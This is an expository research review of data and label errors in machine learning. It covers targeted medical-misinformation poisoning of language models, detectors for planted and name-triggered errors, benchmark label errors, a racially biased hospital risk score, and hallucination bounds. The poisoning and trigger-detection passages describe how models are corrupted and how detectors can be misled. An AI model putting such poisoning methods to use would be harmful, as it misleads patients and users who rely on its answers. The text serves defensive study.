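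In a training set of 100 billion words, even 0.001% is a million words, far more than the handful of altered examples covered by the guarantees against poisoning described earlier. A benchmark might miss the effect. If a false claim turns every answer on one topic from right to wrong, and that topic accounts for one benchmark question in 1,000, the overall score falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

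Such misinformation can also enter training data without an attacker. According to Artsi and colleagues, about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, where false claims can appear by accident.

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that uses biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The defence screens a model's responses for unsafe content. It had an F1 score of 85.7%, where F1 combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful responses that it flags):

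F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall was 91.9%, which together with the F1 score implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The check's usefulness depends on how common harmful responses are. A check that flags 92 of 100 harmful responses and 23 of 100 harmless ones would have roughly the reported F1. Among 1,000 responses of which only ten are harmful, it would catch about nine and raise around 228 false alarms. An advantage of the check is that it doesn't depend on the poisoned model's own confidence or activations.

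Poisoning could also distort a model's confidence. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues altered a model's weights directly. The probability it assigned to false medical statements rose sharply, while its general performance did not change.

### The clean data each method needs

Every detector in these experiments relies on something that the planted error has not affected.

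| Method | Clean reference data |
|---|---|
| **Standard truth probe** | 200 general-knowledge questions with correct answers |
| **Stricter truth probe** | Correctly labelled statements on other topics, including other implanted facts |
| **Jacobian lens** | The model as it was before the error, and a small set of ordinary texts |
| **Probe for name-triggered errors** | Correctly answered questions on the same task, in contexts where the model is truthful |
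| **Anomaly detector** | Easy questions on which the model behaves normally |
| **Knowledge-graph check** | A database of correct medical facts |

General-knowledge questions are easy to collect, but the probe that used them was the easiest to mislead. The stricter probe requires someone who already knows that other implanted facts are false, which is realistic in an experiment but rarely in practice. The Jacobian lens suits a developer who fine-tunes a released model and keeps the original. But if the original's training data already contained the error, the developer has no clean copy to compare with.

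For name-triggered errors, people can check easy questions and hope that the results carry over to hard ones. Mallen and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to choose a threshold for an anomaly detector, because a hard question that the model answers truthfully may also look unusual. Some detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested, including quantum entropy, also use unlabelled questions from the setting where the model will operate. These detectors did modestly better on average, but they are less suitable for catching an error the first time it occurs, because a developer has to collect those questions first.

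Even methods that can learn without labels did better when trained only on trusted examples. Mallen and colleagues tested two probes that look for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Both recovered 54% of the gap on hard Bob questions when trained only on easy Alice questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. The extra data were closer to the test questions but also contained the contexts in which the models gave wrong answers.

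Errors in the reference data can make triggered answers harder to detect. Suppose an internal measurement is centred on 0 for normal answers and on 6 for triggered ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a clean reference set, a typical triggered answer is 6 standard deviations from the centre. If 5% of the reference answers are triggered ones that a checker mistook for normal, the centre moves to 0.3 and the standard deviation grows to 1.65, so the distance falls to 3.5 standard deviations. At 20%, it falls to 1.8, which is no longer very unusual.

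## Observations of test sets, a hospital risk score and released language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers deliberately added the errors. Similar errors also occur by accident, including in test sets that researchers treat as clean.

### Label errors in ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a search for wrong labels in ten public datasets of pictures, text and sound. The researchers flagged suspicious examples with confident learning, the method described earlier that compares labels with a classifier's predictions. Five crowd workers then judged whether each flagged example matched the recorded label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label, the example counted as an error. For the two largest datasets,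 the researchers checked a random sample of the flagged examples and used it to estimate the total number of errors.

| Dataset | Contents | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed, of those checked | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| **CIFAR-10** | Photographs | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| **CIFAR-100** | Photographs | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
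| **Caltech-256** | Photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| **ImageNet** | Photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| **QuickDraw** | Sketches | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 75% | 10.12% |
| **20news** | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| **IMDB** | Film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| **Amazon Reviews** | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| **AudioSet** | Sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

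The average error rate is 3.3%. Label errors affect the comparisons on clean data described earlier, which took the recorded labels as true. In one of them, networks classified about 70% to 75% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. If 5.85% of the labels are faulty, as many as a fifth of the predictions counted as errors may have been reasonable answers, and the comparison penalized any score that gave them high confidence.

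Many of these errors are ambiguous. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, the workers agreed on a different label for only 1,428. They thought 597 pictures showed both classes and 293 showed neither, and they reached no majority on the other 598.

Confident learning also misses errors. To estimate how many, experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with five for the crowd workers. They found a problem with 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the dataset was unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the true error rate is close to 20%, with about 14 percentage points coming from unflagged pictures.

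The 20% figure is based on a broad definition of error that includes pictures showing both classes, which make up more than half of the faulty unflagged pictures. If we count only pictures where the experts preferred the classifier's suggestion to the recorded label, the rate is about 5%. Even then, around three-fifths of the errors are in unflagged pictures.

### How corrected labels change rankings

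Correcting the labels had almost no effect on the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking changed a lot on the 1,428 pictures where the workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th under the corrected labels, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues report the same trend among 13 models on CIFAR-10, but that comparison used only 18 pictures.

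Some reversal was bound to happen, because each of these pictures has an original label and a different corrected one, and a model cannot match both. The way the researchers chose the pictures may also have favoured networks similar to ResNet-50, because the corrected label was always the alternative that a ResNet-50 network had predicted. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

Still, the larger models reproduced more of the annotators' mistakes on pictures outside their training data. The models could not have memorised those labels, so the mistakes must follow patterns that a model can learn. This is evidence that the systematic corruption earlier sections studied with artificial examples also occurs naturally. Northcutt and colleagues could not tell whether the models learned the patterns from errors in the training labels or whether developers had favoured designs that happened to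 match errors in the test labels.

To find out when the errors would affect the overall ranking, they removed correctly labelled pictures from the test set, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones from 2.9%. When it reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels. As an invented example, suppose a large network is right on 80% of ordinary pictures and 20% of originally mislabelled ones, and a small network is right on 78% and 40%. With 2.9% of pictures originally mislabelled, the large network leads by 78.3% to 76.9%. The two are equal at 9.1%, and at 20% the small one leads by 70.4% to 68%. Someone who measured accuracy by the original labels would probably still choose the large one.

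### A risk score that predicted cost

A label can be accurate and still be wrong for its purpose, as in the asthma case. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found a similar problem in a widely used commercial risk score. American health systems use it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are meant for patients with complex health needs, but the manufacturer trained the algorithm to predict medical costs in the coming year, so the recorded label was cost instead of the true label, need.

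The researchers had the scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
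|---|---|---|
| **Average cost at the median score** | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| **Average cost in the top 5% of scores** | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| **Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile** | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At equal scores, Black and white patients went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. This happened because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

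Even a perfect prediction of cost would have this fault. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, a Black patient needs five conditions to get in, while a white patient needs four.

A novelty detector would have had no basis for flagging these patients. About 12% of the patients in the study were Black, and nothing suggests that their claims looked unlike the data used to build the algorithm. Checking calibration to cost would not have revealed the fault either, even if done separately for each race, which is a stricter test than checking everyone together. The members of an ensemble trained on cost would have agreed with each other, and prediction intervals calibrated on cost would have covered the costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science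 Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity test as a well-measured target. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they compared the scores with an outcome other than cost.

### Changing the target

They estimated the effect of the fault in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used each patient's actual number of chronic conditions that year, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance.

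For the other, more realistic estimate, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

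Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need. Patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed, so the count may understate illness among people with less access to care. Blood pressure and laboratory results support the same conclusion without relying on diagnoses, though they also require a visit. The study also assumes, as the health systems do, that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme.

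*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same problem. It compared total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as possible targets, using records from equal numbers of Black and white patients, 1,024 in total. The paper reports that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets. A method like this helps a developer choose among recorded outcomes, but it cannot supply a better one if the records don't contain it.

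### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

The language-model figures given earlier, 9% to 43% in *HACK* and 10% to 40% in the study by Simhi and colleagues, are shares of only the wrong answers that a model gives, inside a new prompt, to questions it otherwise reliably gets right. *HACK* kept a question only if the model answered it correctly six times out of six. That left about 66% of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset and 32% in Natural Questions. Inside the new prompts, the models got 3% to 14% of the kept questions wrong. The share of these wrong answers that counted as certain varied with the model, dataset and measure of certainty. The three measures were the probability of the answer's first word fragment, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely fragments, and how much sampled answers differed in meaning.

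With ordinary-sounding prompts, Mistral 7B got about 9.2% of the kept Natural Questions items wrong. By the first measure, 39.6% of those errors counted as certain, which is about 36 confident errors per 1,000 questions the model could answer. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives about nine per 1,000.

A new prompt could cause an error without being misleading. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to give truthful and accurate responses.

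In one test by Simhi and colleagues, Mistral's answers counted as "certain" if their probability was above only 0.5, and about 20% of the wrong answers were above that threshold. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. That is a more serious problem, because an operator would be likely to trust those answers.

*HACK* also compared ways of stopping these errors. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on wrong answers in general but much worse on confident ones. Linear probes on the models' internal activations did better. A probe trained on a set that over-represented confident errors did best, though it still missed many of them. A developer needs an accurate answer key to train such a probe.

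Different models tended to make these errors on different questions. The overlap between two models' sets of errors was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means the sets are identical. Comparing two models' answers might therefore catch many of these errors, though not errors that both models learned from the same false text.

The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so these percentages may not apply to current systems. The procedure also excludes every question that a model never answered correctly, which was about 30% of TriviaQA and over 60% of Natural Questions. The excluded questions include those where the model has firmly learned a falsehood from its training text as well as those where it does not know the answer, so the 9% to 43% range does not measure how common learned falsehoods are.

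### Errors from valid training text

A model can produce falsehoods even if it was trained only on true statements. Kalai and colleagues prove this by relating the writing of statements to an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task come from the training text, and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do the task by accepting statements whose probability is above a threshold of 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is:

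share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Intuitively, a falsehood that passes as valid has a fairly high probability, so the model will sometimes produce it.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. If the misclassification rate is 10% and δ is 0.02, at least 17% of the responses are false.

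Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a form of calibration, but unlike the calibration discussed in earlier sections, it does not compare confidence with accuracy. They show that training with log loss tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% do, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. The argument uses Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations seen only once so far.

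*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested this with very simple language models, each trained on 10,000 true statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about zero to about 50%. In further tests, which included fine-tuned language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%. These are controlled experiments, but they confirm that models can generate falsehoods without any false training data.

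Errors of this kind should be easier to detect than learned falsehoods, because a well-calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday would give each date a probability of only about 0.3%. But if the training text repeated a wrong date many times, the model could give that date a high probability. Kalai and colleagues treat false training text as a separate cause of error ("garbage in, garbage out") and do not include it in their bound. They note that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

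Later training can also make confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a 2023 measurement by OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training but less so after reinforcement learning. In both cases, an answer counted as right if it matched the answer key. The result is evidence of how calibration can change in training, but it is weak evidence of how well calibrated current models are, because GPT-4 is now an old model.

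### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", which encourages the guessing described earlier. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and giving one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the expected score for answering is −1 at 80% confidence (0.8 − 0.2 × 9) and 0.5 at 95% confidence. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.1 for abstaining.

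Most benchmarks may not have an answer key accurate enough for this scoring. Northcutt and colleagues found that an average of 3.3% of the recorded answers in their datasets were wrong. At that error rate, a model that always gave the true answer would score 0.967 − 0.033 × 9 = 0.67 instead of 1. A model that had learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key would score higher.

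### Tracing an error to its cause

When a released model confidently gives the wrong birthplace for a real person, a user cannot tell the cause from the answer alone. The training text may have contained the wrong place. The model may have based its answer on the person's surname, as the models did in the experiment with fictional people. Or it may have learned the right place but failed to produce it for this prompt.

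Rephrasing the question can reveal the last of these causes, because the model will sometimes answer correctly. Telling the other two apart would require searching the training text for the false claim, and finding it would not prove that it caused the answer. Retraining the model without the claim would be a stronger test, but this is rarely affordable for a large model.

People can also find errors only where they have an independent answer to compare with. Trivia datasets provide one for facts that people thought worth asking about, and the crowd workers provided one for the pictures a classifier had flagged. Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory results as well as the algorithm's inputs and predictions. They note that such access is unusual because most algorithms used on this scale are proprietary.
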